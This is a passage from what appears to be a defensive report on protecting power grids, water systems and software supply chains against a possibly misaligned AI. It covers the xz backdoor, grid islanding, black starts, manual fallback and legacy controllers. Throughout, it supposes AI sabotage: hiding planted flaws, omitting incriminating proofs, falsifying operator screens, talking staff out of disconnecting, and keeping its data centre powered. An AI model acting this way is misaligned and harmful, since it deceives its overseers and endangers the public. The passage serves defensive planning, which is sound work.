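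Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. The malicious code took effect only in builds for one common type of Linux machine, and the backdoor avoided running under some of the tools investigators use.

The programmer Andres Freund found the xz backdoor because logins had become slow. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured 0.8 seconds for a login attempt that used to take 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks memory use. Jia Tan had already published changes to hide those errors and had discussed the changes on mailing lists as ordinary fixes. Freund reported the backdoor on 29 March, when it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

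Testing compression would not have exposed the backdoor, because compression still worked. A reproducible build from the release archive would still have contained the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line, and anyone can automate that comparison. Code written by an AI needs the same check to confirm that the code people reviewed is the code that goes into the build.

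Freund's discovery also depended on the attacker's carelessness. A more skilled author might have avoided the half-second delay, so this is not a reliable way to catch an AI. Still, measuring how long a gateway takes and where it sends data takes little effort and can reveal behaviour that isn't in any specification.

SSH did not need XZ Utils. Several versions of Linux had added a feature to SSH that used a library called libsystemd, which brought in XZ Utils' compression code. Solar Designer (2024) reported in April that SSH's developers had written their own version of the feature without that library. Removing unnecessary code like this protects the gateway regardless of who wrote the code.

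Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of recent changes to the Linux kernel that involved the same person. If investigators found one fault that an AI model had planted, they would have to examine everything else that model had written, possibly for thousands of companies. Manufacturers should therefore record which model wrote each piece of code.

### What to accept from an untrusted author

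How much trust a piece of work requires depends on whether someone else can check it completely.

| Work done by the AI | When to accept it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A reported flaw | The AI's test input triggers it | How serious it is |
| A proof | Comparator and an independent checker accept it | Whether it proves the right thing |
| A compiled program | A separate team's build matches it | Whether the source code and compiler are sound |
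| A translation | A proof shows that it meets a specification for every input | Whether the specification covers enough |
| A patch | People have read it, and the tests and proofs still pass | Whether it changes anything unrelated |
| A report that no flaws remain | Never on the AI's word alone | Whether other searchers agree |
| A specification | Never on the AI's word alone | All of it |

Demski's objection is strongest when an AI reports that no flaws remain, because it could have found one and concealed it. The manufacturer can plant some flaws and see whether the AI reports them, but a misaligned AI might report those and withhold the real ones. Having human researchers and several companies' models look for flaws helps, unless they all miss or conceal the same one.

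AI is now writing specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that chose what to prove about three real programs, with almost no human labour. It produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. This is a good way to find accidental errors, but a misaligned AI could prove a thousand harmless facts about the gateway and omit the one that would expose its marker.

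Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presents a stronger case against human involvement. Its software generated specifications for 1,276 translations from a textbook, so no person had to define what "correct" meant for each one. This works because a translation has an original to match. People then need to check only the rule that generates the specifications, which is far less work than checking all 1,276. But the rule would carry over any mistake in the original, such as the wrong buffer size in the camera code, and a new security requirement for the gateway has no original to match.

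De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language to people who cannot read the mathematics. An untrusted AI could easily use these explanations to cause the misunderstanding that Ruthenis fears. Counterexamples are safer, because people can check them. For example, Runtime Verification's engineers wrote a statement that looked obviously true about the camera code, but the AI prover Aleph found a case in which it was false, and the engineers corrected it.

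For the hilltop tank, an engineer who knows the pumps and a security specialist could write the gateway's specification before any AI starts on the code. They could list a few dozen messages, decide by hand which ones the gateway should accept, and check that the specification gives the same answers. The list should include a request for a dangerous water level sent with a valid login, since an AI might have no reason to point out that case.

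## Splitting and restarting a power grid after its control software is lost

If a misaligned AI got past every software defence and took over a grid company's control room, the operators would have to assume that their screens showed false readings and that their commands might not reach the substations. They could still split the grid into islands to contain the damage, then restart the parts that had gone dark. Grid companies could do both before they had computers, but much of the equipment they would need for this now runs on software too.

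### Why supply and demand must match every second

A grid stores almost no electricity, so power stations have to generate as much as customers use at every moment. Their generators are heavy machines that all spin in step. If the stations generate too little, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning machines, which slow down. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, so the frequency falls in a shortage and rises in a surplus. The stored energy, called inertia, gives the grid a few seconds to correct the balance.

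*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 30 identical power stations that together supply 30,000 MW. If one fails, each of the other 29 supplies an extra 34 MW from the energy of its spinning generator. The frequency falls to about 59.7 Hz after one second and 59.5 Hz after two, when most American grids start disconnecting customers automatically. Governors, the devices that control a generator's speed, open steam or water valves to prevent this, but the valves take time to move.

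### How an island forms

Islanding has five steps:

1. Relays, devices that monitor a line and can trip its breakers, detect a dangerous reading. Operators may also decide to separate because they no longer trust a neighbour's systems.
2. Breakers open on the tie lines, which connect the area to the rest of the grid.
3. The island balances itself by disconnecting customers if it is short of power, or generators if it has too much.
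4. One generator holds the frequency steady and the others follow it.
5. Staff match the island's frequency, voltage and timing to the neighbouring grid's, then close a tie line.

The third step leaves the least time. Suppose an island has 900 MW of generation and 1,200 MW of load, because it used to import the other 300 MW. Its generators have a combined rating (S) of 1,200 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to the megawatt. Their inertia constant (H) is 4 seconds, which means that the spinning parts store enough energy to supply that full rating for 4 seconds. The normal frequency is f0 and the shortfall is ΔP, so the frequency first falls at:

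f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S) = 60 × 300 / (2 × 4 × 1,200) = 1.9 Hz per second

The machines store 4,800 megawatt-seconds, and the shortfall uses up 300 of those, or 6.25%, in the first second. Stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so the speed falls by about half that percentage, which is why the formula has a 2.

The island would reach 59.5 Hz in 0.27 seconds and 58 Hz in 1.1 seconds. Somewhere below 58 Hz, generators start disconnecting themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. The island therefore has to shed load in under a second, much faster than any operator could react.

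Shedding exactly 300 MW would stop the fall but leave the frequency low. If relays instead shed 360 MW of load 0.2 seconds after the frequency fell below 59.5 Hz, the frequency would bottom out near 59.1 Hz and return to 60 Hz in a little over two seconds. The governors would then have to reduce output to stop the frequency from rising further, since generators also disconnect when it is too high. Real schemes shed load in stages because nobody knows the size of the shortage in advance.

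### Whether the emergency devices are software too

Load-shedding relays measure the grid's frequency locally and trip their own breakers, so they still work if an attacker has captured the control room. But an attacker may be able to reach the relays themselves.

| Task | What does it | Exposure to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Detect trouble and open the ties | Protective relays and breakers | Many relays are small computers that engineers can reach over a network |
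| Shed load | Underfrequency relays | They act locally, but an intruder may be able to change their settings |
| Hold the frequency | Governors | Most now use electronic sensors and digital controls |
| Reconnect | A synchronising relay, or a technician with instruments | A technician can do it without the network |

If an intruder changed a relay's threshold, the change might go unnoticed until the island needed the relay to trip. Utilities can reduce this risk by allowing changes only from the relay's front panel. Technicians can also feed a false low-frequency signal into the relay during maintenance to see whether it trips.

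The US energy regulator asked grid operators what they would do if a cyberattack disabled the digital controls of the generator that keeps an island's frequency steady (FERC, 2017). They said they would switch to another generator or rely on another island. This is a good plan for an attack on one plant, but a much weaker one if all the generators use the same model of controller, because one flaw could then disable the backups too.

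### Two separations of Spain and Portugal

On 24 July 2021, Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid for about an hour. According to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe*, some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage.

On 28 April 2025 the peninsula separated again and its grid collapsed completely, leaving about 55 million people without power. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that the cause was excessive voltage, not a shortage of power. A long line that carries little current pushes the voltage up, and power plants can counteract this. Spanish wind and solar plants did so only in proportion to their own output. When high voltage made one plant disconnect, that plant stopped holding the voltage down and the lines carried less current, so the voltage rose further and more plants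 disconnected.

In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, more than 2,500 MW of generation was lost in about 78 seconds. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, started as designed, but the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded that it could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Load shedding may also have raised the voltage further, because it leaves lines carrying less current.

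The investigators attributed the blackout to a combination of technical weaknesses, but an attacker could exploit the same gap in protection. A misaligned AI that controlled many solar plants would have no reason to cause the kind of failure that load-shedding relays are built to stop. Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through programmable inverters, and Bialek warns that engineers still do not understand well how large numbers of inverters interact. Half an hour before the collapse, the controls of a single renewable plant had set off voltage and power swings across the peninsula.

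### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations can't start without electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. Restarting a dead grid, called a black start, therefore begins with the few plants that can start by themselves, usually hydroelectric stations or gas turbines. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) divides the work into four phases. Operators split the grid into sections with one self-starting plant each, use that plant to start the section's other plants, reconnect customers, and finally join the sections.

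Reconnecting customers too quickly can shut the section down again. Suppose a section has one 100 MVA hydroelectric generator with an inertia constant of 3 seconds, and the operator reconnects a district that normally uses 10 MW. By the same formula, the frequency starts falling at 1 Hz per second. After a long outage, however, refrigerators and heaters switch on all at once. If the district draws 20 MW, the frequency falls twice as fast, and the relays may disconnect customers the operator has just reconnected.

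**Fuel.** Gas Processing News' *Texas (U.S.) grid over relies on natural gas to restore power* (2023) reports that all 28 of the Texas grid's self-starting plants used natural gas as their main fuel during the 2021 winter storm. A joint study by US regulators, quoted in EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors key*, found that producing, processing or transporting gas requires electricity in most cases. A plant that needs gas from a pipeline with electric compressors might therefore be unable to start during a blackout. Fuel stored on site avoids this problem until it runs out.

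FERC's study of eight American grid operators assumed a blackout in which they had also lost SCADA, the system they use to monitor and control equipment remotely. All eight said they could still restart, but more slowly and with many more people. Crews would drive to substations, read the voltages and report them by radio or satellite phone, while control room staff tracked progress with coloured pins on paper diagrams. Crews in Ukraine closed breakers by hand after the 2015 cyberattack there.

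The batteries that power a substation's own equipment may run out before the grid is fully restarted. They typically last at least eight hours, while the operators expected a full restart to take more than a day even with working software. Some companies have permanent generators at the substations they would restart first, but others would have to bring in portable ones. One operator pointed out that fuel trucks may be stuck behind electric garage doors.

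FERC's findings probably make the industry as a whole look better prepared than it is, because FERC chose companies it considered competent and they described their plans without having to carry them out. The operators said that if a cyberattack had caused the blackout and had not been fully removed, they might keep the islands separate to avoid another wide blackout.

### How Spain and Portugal came back

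The Iberian restart shows how hard the job is even with no one interfering. ENTSO-E (2025) gives most of the times in this table, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, gives the last:

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapsed |
| 12:44 | A line from France brought power back to the border |
| 13:04 | The connection with Morocco was live again |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two self-starting plants came on after failed attempts |
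| 18:36 | A line from Spain began to speed up Portugal's recovery |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid was complete |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid was complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand was back |

Several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, had to wait for power from their neighbours because their black starts failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that voice communications failed at power plants and local distribution companies, and that uncontrollable solar and wind generation made the islands unstable. The main grid companies' communications kept working.

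Sixteen hours was therefore a good result under fairly favorable conditions. France and Morocco could still supply power, and the operators could trust their screens. If an AI had attacked the whole European grid, Spain might have had to rely on the black starts that failed. ENTSO-E's expert panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. That would have been long enough for this blackout, but a restart without SCADA might take longer.

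### DARPA's exercises on Plum Island

From 2017 to 2020 DARPA tested whether engineers could restart a grid while someone was still attacking it. Its RADICS programme built miniature substations on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island that could run on its own grid. Volunteers from real utilities had to bring power to a "critical asset" by starting one substation after another, while professional testers attacked their equipment. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* reports that the lines were live at 13.2 kilovolts.

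Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, said in DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) that a cyberattack can "make the grid not tell you the truth". For example, a screen might show that a dead substation had power, so nobody would try to restore it. Several of the tools therefore measured the grid without relying on its control system. One sensor picked up the faint radio signals that a controller gives off and compared them with the pattern its normal software produces. An intruder who altered the controller's program and falsified its readings would still have to reproduce that pattern to avoid detection.

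The seventh and last exercise, in October 2020, lasted five days and involved three mock utilities that had to supply each other. For the first time, the tools were operated by utility staff and the National Guard rather than by the researchers who had built them. DARPA says the tools proved able to catch threats on the grid, and some became commercial products. Its account omits detection rates and restart times, so it is hard to judge how close the attackers came to winning.

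RADICS also left some problems unsolved. Investigators had no standard way to extract evidence of an intrusion from grid devices, so a crew might restart a substation without knowing whether its relays were compromised. Operators who lose their software may also need weeks to model tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype that does this in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop, which a utility could keep disconnected until needed.

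T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* notes that no group of utilities has ever had to restart together, without phones or the internet, after a cyberattack. The US Energy Department has continued the Plum Island training in an exercise called Liberty Eclipse. The attackers at Plum Island were people, so a utility preparing for a misaligned AI should repeat the exercise with many copies of a current model attacking all the substations at once.

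### Microgrids and grid-forming inverters

A microgrid is a small power network, such as one serving a hospital or a neighbourhood, that has its own generation and can disconnect from the main grid. It can keep essential services running while engineers restart the rest of the grid. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) surveys methods for restarting local networks from solar panels, wind turbines and batteries by forming microgrids and supplying critical customers first.

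A grid-forming inverter sets the grid's frequency itself, so a battery with one can act as the first generator in a black start. Ordinary inverters cannot do this alone, because they follow a frequency that other machines have set. Denholm and colleagues wrote in 2020 that research suggested it might be possible to run grids with little or no inertia by using grid-forming inverters. Batteries can also respond to a shortage much faster than steam valves, which would help in the 300 MW example if the batteries had enough charge.

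Adding small generators does not necessarily make a grid more resilient, as the unstable Iberian islands showed. Grid-forming inverters are also computers, and many restoration methods in the 2025 survey depend on real-time data or machine learning. A microgrid meant to stay out of a misaligned AI's control should be able to start from a local switch with its internet connection unplugged.

A diesel generator may be enough for the hilltop tank. If the pump uses 400 kilowatt-hours a day, the generator would burn roughly 120 litres, so a 1,000-litre fuel tank would last about eight days.

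### What islanding would deny an AI

Splitting the grid into islands limits how far a failure spreads. An AI that controlled the power stations in one island could threaten the people there but could not bring down neighbouring islands through the power lines, which would greatly reduce its leverage. But the AI would remain in any equipment it had already entered, and if every island uses the same make of relay, it may be inside all of them. Operators would have to cut the data links between islands as well as the power lines.

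Staying split also causes outages. In the worked example, the island can supply only three-quarters of its load. If the company shared the shortage equally, every customer would be without power for six hours a day until the island reconnected. An AI that could keep the operators afraid to reconnect would gain some leverage from the split.

During a blackout, an AI could keep running for as long as its data centre has fuel. Backup diesel generators often have enough for a day or two, while a site with its own gas turbines can run for as long as gas arrives. A wide blackout might eventually stop the gas, because many pipeline compressors need electricity. However, some restoration plans put compressor stations among the first customers to get power back, so crews restarting the grid could also restore the data centre's gas supply. To prevent this, the gas company would need to be able to close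 the valve to that site by hand.

Grid companies can plan for this before any attack. If the 300 MW shortage in the example matched the demand of one large data centre, disconnecting that site first would balance the island without cutting off any homes. Hospitals and banks that rely on the data centre would need somewhere else to run their software. The company should also reconnect the data centre last, after someone has checked what is running there, because a sudden change in such a large load could black out a newly restarted island.

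## Running plants by hand and limiting what software can damage

A diesel generator can power the hilltop tank's pump through a blackout, but it does not help if an intruder has altered the controller's program. The water company then needs a manual fallback, in which staff run the equipment by hand because they have lost its control software or no longer trust it. Staff may take an hour to reach the pumping station, so the company also needs physical limits that stop the software from wrecking the pump before they arrive.

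### From software to people, step by step

Manual fallback has five steps. Staff decide they cannot trust the software, disconnect it, take control at the equipment, run the plant at reduced output, and rebuild the software from clean copies.

Deciding when to disconnect is difficult because a tampered controller can look much like a faulty sensor. Writing down the triggers in advance makes the decision easier. For example, the operator disconnects if the level on the screen differs from the gauge on the tank by more than 20 centimetres and nobody can explain why within ten minutes. The night operator needs the authority to do this alone, because AI models have already reached the industrial controls of a test network in about 16 minutes.

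The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) describes a five-stage plan for an imaginary electricity company to disconnect its systems. The company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises. Third, it cuts every link between its office and control networks. Fourth, it drops the less important links to other companies' control networks, and finally it isolates its vital systems completely. Going in stages keeps more of the business running while the threat is uncertain. A company that suspects an AI is already inside its control network should go straight to the last stage.

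The directorate recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan and disconnecting all the vital systems at once in a rehearsal. A partial test might not reveal, for example, that the control room computers cannot log anyone in without a server in the office.

Once the software is disconnected, staff need hand controls that work without it. Many pump panels have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto". In the "hand" position it should start the motor directly, but on some newer panels it only sends a request to the PLC, which an intruder may have reprogrammed. The company can check which kind it has by unplugging the PLC during maintenance and trying the switch.

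Hand control also takes many people. Suppose a utility has 16 sites that each need a visit every four hours, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive. One worker can cover six sites, so the utility needs three workers on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours and each person works 40, so the utility needs about 13 trained people. They need paper forms for the readings, and radios that work without the internet or the mobile network.

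Output usually falls when a plant is run by hand, because a person cannot adjust a pump every few seconds. A worker could fill the hilltop tank to a high mark, switch off the pump and return before the water reached a low mark. The company should decide beforehand how much water the hospital needs each day, and ask other customers to use less if necessary.

To rebuild, staff need offline copies of each controller's firmware, settings and program, and some spare controllers. The FBI and EPA advise checking a backup for malicious changes before restoring it, because if an intruder has been present for months, all the recent backups may contain those changes. Isolation also creates risks, because systems miss security patches and staff have to move files on USB drives, which can carry malware.

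The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months. CISA, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, advises operators to prepare for "weeks to months".

### Ukraine in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' controls at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the three attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) found that one company lost 30 substations for three hours. The longest outages lasted about six hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*.

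Crews restored power by working at the substations, but two months later all three companies were still running under constraints because the attackers had wiped computers and corrupted the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations. The attackers had also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report outages. A utility planning to work by hand therefore has to protect its backup power and telephones as well as its controllers.

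The recovery in Ukraine is good evidence that trained crews can undo this kind of disruption within hours. But E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack's effect on the national grid as low, and the attackers did not keep fighting the crews for control.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had to manage without most of its computers after a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. Hydro shut down its network, refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

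Hydro's unit that shapes aluminium into components was disrupted most. Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) reports its output at 50% two days after the attack. By mid-April, Hydro put the unit's "average value creation" at 85–90%. Hydro's other businesses ran close to normal, although some needed a lot of extra manual work.

Some machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand, so retired workers came back to help. Halvor Molland, a Hydro executive, says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that "a few too many buttons" had been removed for efficiency. A Belgian plant carried on almost as usual because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. At another plant, staff printed orders from old computers they had found in storage, and salespeople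 carried the printouts to the machines, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*.

TIME's *This Company Was Hit With a Devastating Ransomware Attack* (2021) reports that Hydro relied on pen and paper for about three weeks and took up to three months to restore some systems. It could make simple products by hand but not the most sophisticated ones. Hydro estimated the total cost at about 800 million kroner, then roughly $90 million.

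Hydro had an important advantage because its production equipment was not directly connected to the computer systems the attackers encrypted. Most of its factories lost their order books and customer lists but kept their controllers. A company whose PLCs might be under an intruder's control would probably do worse.

### The water utilities in July 2026

According to the FBI and EPA, the harm from the July 2026 attacks on American water systems depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that Plymouth's crews disconnected the compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations from the cellular network, then worked by hand until the breach was resolved. In Braham, workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90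 minutes. They had time to work carefully because the town's tower usually holds enough water for two days.

CISA also mentions "sustained manual operations" but doesn't say where or for how long. The attacker mostly locked these utilities out. An attacker who had planted a malicious program in Braham's backup could have regained control when the town restored it.

### Equipment that nobody can run by hand

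For solar farms, large batteries and modern wind turbines, the manual fallback is to turn the equipment off. A solar farm's inverters switch current on and off thousands of times a second to match the grid. A worker can open the farm's breaker but cannot do this switching by hand. Large batteries need software to monitor the temperature and charge of thousands of cells, and a modern wind turbine continually adjusts the angle of its blades.

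Companies that generate power at scattered sites often control hundreds of them over networks that belong to telephone companies. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that complete isolation may not be feasible for dispersed sites, and recommends stronger protection at the edge of the network and the ability to rebuild quickly. As grids depend more on these sites, they need enough other generation that staff can run locally.

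Some chemical reactions are also too fast for staff to control by hand. If a reaction gives off heat, and the heat speeds up the reaction, the temperature can run away before an operator understands the alarm. Staff can still press an emergency stop that cuts off the ingredients and starts the cooling. But stopping a plant can be dangerous or expensive. If an aluminium smelter stops, the metal can solidify inside the equipment, which is one reason Hydro kept its smelters going partly by hand.

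### Limits that no command can override

After the July attacks, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, called for water plants to have physical safety mechanisms as well as manual controls. A spring-loaded relief valve is a simple example. The spring holds a disc over an opening in a pipe, and the valve opens when the pressure (p) times the area of the disc (A) exceeds the force of the spring. For a disc of 5 square centimetres and a limit of 10 bar, or 1,000,000 pascals, the spring must push with:

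p × A = 1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500 newtons

An intruder cannot change the spring by sending a message, although someone with a spanner can.

The hilltop tank could have two float switches wired into the pump's starter, with no software between them. One cuts the power when the tank is too full. The other starts the pump when the tank is too empty, even if the PLC has ordered it to stop:

pump runs = not too full and (PLC command or too empty)

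An AI that controlled the PLC could then move the water level only between the two floats, as long as the well and the power supply kept working. A timer relay could also prevent the pump from restarting within five minutes, because rapid switching can send pressure surges down the pipe and burst it.

Electrical equipment can have similar protection. In an older analogue relay, the current itself moves a disc or an arm that trips the breaker, and a technician sets the limit with a dial. Many companies have replaced these with digital relays, which are more flexible and record what happened during a fault. They could keep an analogue relay as a second layer of protection on the equipment that would take longest to replace.

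Physical limits need maintenance, because floats stick and valves corrode. A limit that is too tight will stop the plant during normal work, and staff may bypass it with a piece of wire. A limit also can't stop a bad command that is within the permitted range.

### The Aurora test and the Triton attack

Software can physically destroy machinery without exploiting a flaw in its code. In 2007 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, demonstrated this on a 27-ton generator in a test called Aurora. EPRI, an electricity research institute, explains that the engineers repeatedly opened the breaker between the generator and the grid and closed it when the two were out of step. Each time, the grid wrenched the rotor back into step, and the stress damaged the generator. The test lasted three minutes and took almost a year to plan, according to MuckRock's *Aurora*.

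Control Global's *18 years later* says that the engineers used the relays' existing settings and no malicious code, although accounts of the test often describe it as hacking. Power Magazine adds that they did not disable any protective equipment. Rewriting the relays' software in Rust would therefore have made no difference. A specification could forbid the dangerous sequence, but only if its author had thought of it. Engineers can also install a dedicated device that keeps the breaker open after such a separation and whose settings can be changed only at the device itself. This protection matters because large generators can take many months to replace, whereas staff can reload software in hours.

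In 2017 attackers targeted a refinery's safety controllers, which were there to prevent physical damage. A US indictment accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, of using malware called Triton against the refinery, which was outside the United States. The Record reports that Gladkikh and others designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working. Instead it caused a fault, and the controllers shut the refinery down twice. The refinery's work involved sulphur, which can be dangerous if it escapes or ignites (Fortune, 2022).

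The refinery was safe because its controllers responded to the fault by shutting down, but a more careful attacker might not have caused the fault. A mechanical relief valve would have opened even if Triton had worked as intended, so each serious hazard should have at least one protection that contains no software. The shutdowns were still costly, and an AI could cause one deliberately by triggering a plant's protections. Physical limits can prevent an attacker from destroying equipment, but they often do so by stopping the plant, which still causes an outage.

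### Choosing where to add a limit

No company can afford a mechanical backup for every command. Idaho National Laboratory's method for choosing is called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a determined attacker will get in, and has four stages:

1. Staff list the worst things an attacker could make the equipment do, and rank them by how much harm they would cause.
2. For the worst few, they map everything involved, including controllers, suppliers, manuals and maintenance laptops.
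3. They work through the attack from the attacker's side, to see what it would have to know, reach and change.
4. They remove one of those requirements, preferably by changing the equipment so that the outcome becomes physically impossible.

Suppose the water company puts a poisonous dose of chlorine at the top of its list. Its treatment works handles a steady 1,000 cubic metres of water a day, and the US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4 milligrams per litre, which allows 4 kilograms of chlorine a day. If the company fits a dosing pump that cannot deliver more than 3 kilograms a day, no command can push the average above 3 milligrams per litre. Chlorine could still build up if the water stopped while the pump kept running, so an electrician should wire the pump to run only when water is flowing.

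This approach is useful against AI because an AI may find unknown software flaws, but it has to do its damage through the same valves and motors as any other attacker. The list of possible physical disasters is also much shorter than the list of possible attacks. Staff could still overlook a disaster, especially one that involves several machines that are each within their limits. They should keep the finished list on paper, since an intruder could use it to choose targets.

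### How an AI could defeat the fallback

**False readings.** Staff will not start working by hand if their screens look normal, and the intruders in the 2026 campaign had already falsified some operators' displays. CISA advises in its Ukraine alert planning as if the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". A worker could read the gauge on the hilltop tank once a day and compare it with the screen. If a full tank lasts two days and an AI secretly stops the pump just after one reading, the worker will find about a day's water left at the next reading. The gauge's reading must not pass through the controller that staff are checking.

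**Many sites at once.** E-ISAC and SANS recommend that utilities borrow staff and spare equipment from each other, which works when only one of them is in trouble. If 30 utilities each needed 13 people, as in the earlier example, they would need 390 in total and have nobody to lend. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators will also compete for fuel, chemicals and suppliers' engineers in a crisis. Each utility therefore needs enough people and spares of its own for the first few days, and controls simple enough for a retired worker or a neighbour to learn quickly.

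There seems to be no public case of an attacker talking operators out of disconnecting, but an AI could easily try. It might phone in the voice of the supplier's engineer and say that a strange reading is a known display fault. The AI that schedules the pumps could make the same claim on screen and add, correctly, that disconnecting will leave some homes with low water pressure. A sensible rule is that only a reading taken at the tank can cancel a trigger to disconnect. Managers can test the rule by having someone play the engineer during a drill.

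An AI could also do the reverse and cause false alarms until tired staff stopped responding. This is harder to prevent, but it works less well against a company that can cheaply run its plants by hand. If the crew already practices manual operation one day every three months, a false alarm can count as the next practice day.

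## Choosing what to do with old equipment that cannot be fixed in time

Suppose the controller at the hilltop tank is 18 years old and its maker stopped issuing updates years ago. The water company cannot patch it or rewrite its firmware, and has no budget for a new one until 2031. A large utility may own hundreds of legacy systems like this. Owners cannot replace them all before AI models become much better at attacking them, so they have to choose which to replace first and find other ways to protect the rest.

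### How much old equipment is in use

Nobody has counted all the old equipment still in use. Many plant-wide control systems have been running for twenty years or more, according to Jung's *Managing the impact of outdated control systems*, an article from the manufacturer ABB. Control Design's *Why you should upgrade your control system every 10 years* mentions PLCs that have been in use for more than 40 years.

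Old versions of Windows are common too. In TXOne Networks' *The Legacy OT Dilemma Part 2* (2026), a survey of 550 senior decision-makers in six European countries, six in ten said that legacy Windows made up at least half of their operational technology. TXOne sells protection for such computers, so it benefits from a high figure. But government offices, which are much easier to update than plants, are in a similar state. The South Australian Auditor-General's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) classed 49% of 11,602 hardware devices as legacy.

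Many of the devices that attackers can reach are also out of date. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 OT devices on the public internet, although some were probably decoys set up to study attackers. About 1,200 were Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw, public for more than seven years, that lets an outsider run code. Attackers targeted the same model in American water systems in July 2026.

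Unlike those owners, others have no patch to install. In 2014 Siemens introduced encryption and login checks for its newer controllers, but the older S7-300 cannot run the update. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 25% of industrial security advisories in 2025 came with no patch or other remedy.

### OT:ICEFALL and equipment that was never secure

Some equipment was unsafe when it left the factory. In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of products that were "insecure by design", meaning that their makers had left out basic protections such as a proper login check. CISA (2022) reported 56 flaws. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* reports 61 by the end of the project a year later, in more than 100 device models from 13 makers. Project Basecamp had found the same kind of weakness ten years earlier.

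*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) covers 45 product families from ten makers. Every one had at least one trivial weakness. 78% did not check new firmware for a digital signature, and none checked the control program for one. Only 17% of the devices had a physical switch with separate "run" and "program" positions, so the water company's controller may lack this protection.

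Yet 74% of the products had a security certificate. A utility that replaces an old controller with a certified one therefore still has to check that the new one verifies firmware and requires a login. Rodda and Mavroudis think makers are gradually improving their designs, but found in 2025 that legacy devices and insecure protocols still dominated.

### Why replacement is slow

The most common obstacle in TXOne's survey was compatibility with other old equipment, which 54% of respondents named. Cost came next at 38%, then the risk of downtime at 35%. A new controller may not work with the old sensors or the control room's software, so replacing it can require replacing many other devices.

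A controller that runs a hazardous process often needs a safety certificate. aDolus' *The wretched state of OT firmware patching* explains that certificates are expensive, so makers often don't get one for every version of their firmware. The owner then has to wait for the next certified version.

A plant that shuts down once a year can replace only as many controllers as its staff can install and test during the shutdown. Switching off old equipment is also risky. Control Design warns that components may fail when someone turns the power back on, and that perhaps only one person still at the plant will know how to program the spare.

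The source code for an old controller may be lost, leaving only the machine code, which lacks the names and comments that explained the program. Engineers then have to work out, for example, why a pump waits 40 seconds before starting. AI can probably speed this up, but someone still has to test the new program on the real pump.

**Supplier capacity.** Few engineering firms know both the old equipment and the new. They could hire and train more people, but will be reluctant to do so for a rush of work that ends within a few years.

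### How much would remain after four years

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that every controller lasts 25 years and that their ages are evenly spread. One in 25, or 4%, then reaches the end of its life each year. After t years, the share of today's controllers still in use is:

1 − 0.04 × t

If owners tripled the pace, they would replace 12% of today's controllers each year.

| Years from now | Still in use at 4% a year | Still in use at 12% a year |
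|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 88% |
| 4 | 84% | 52% |
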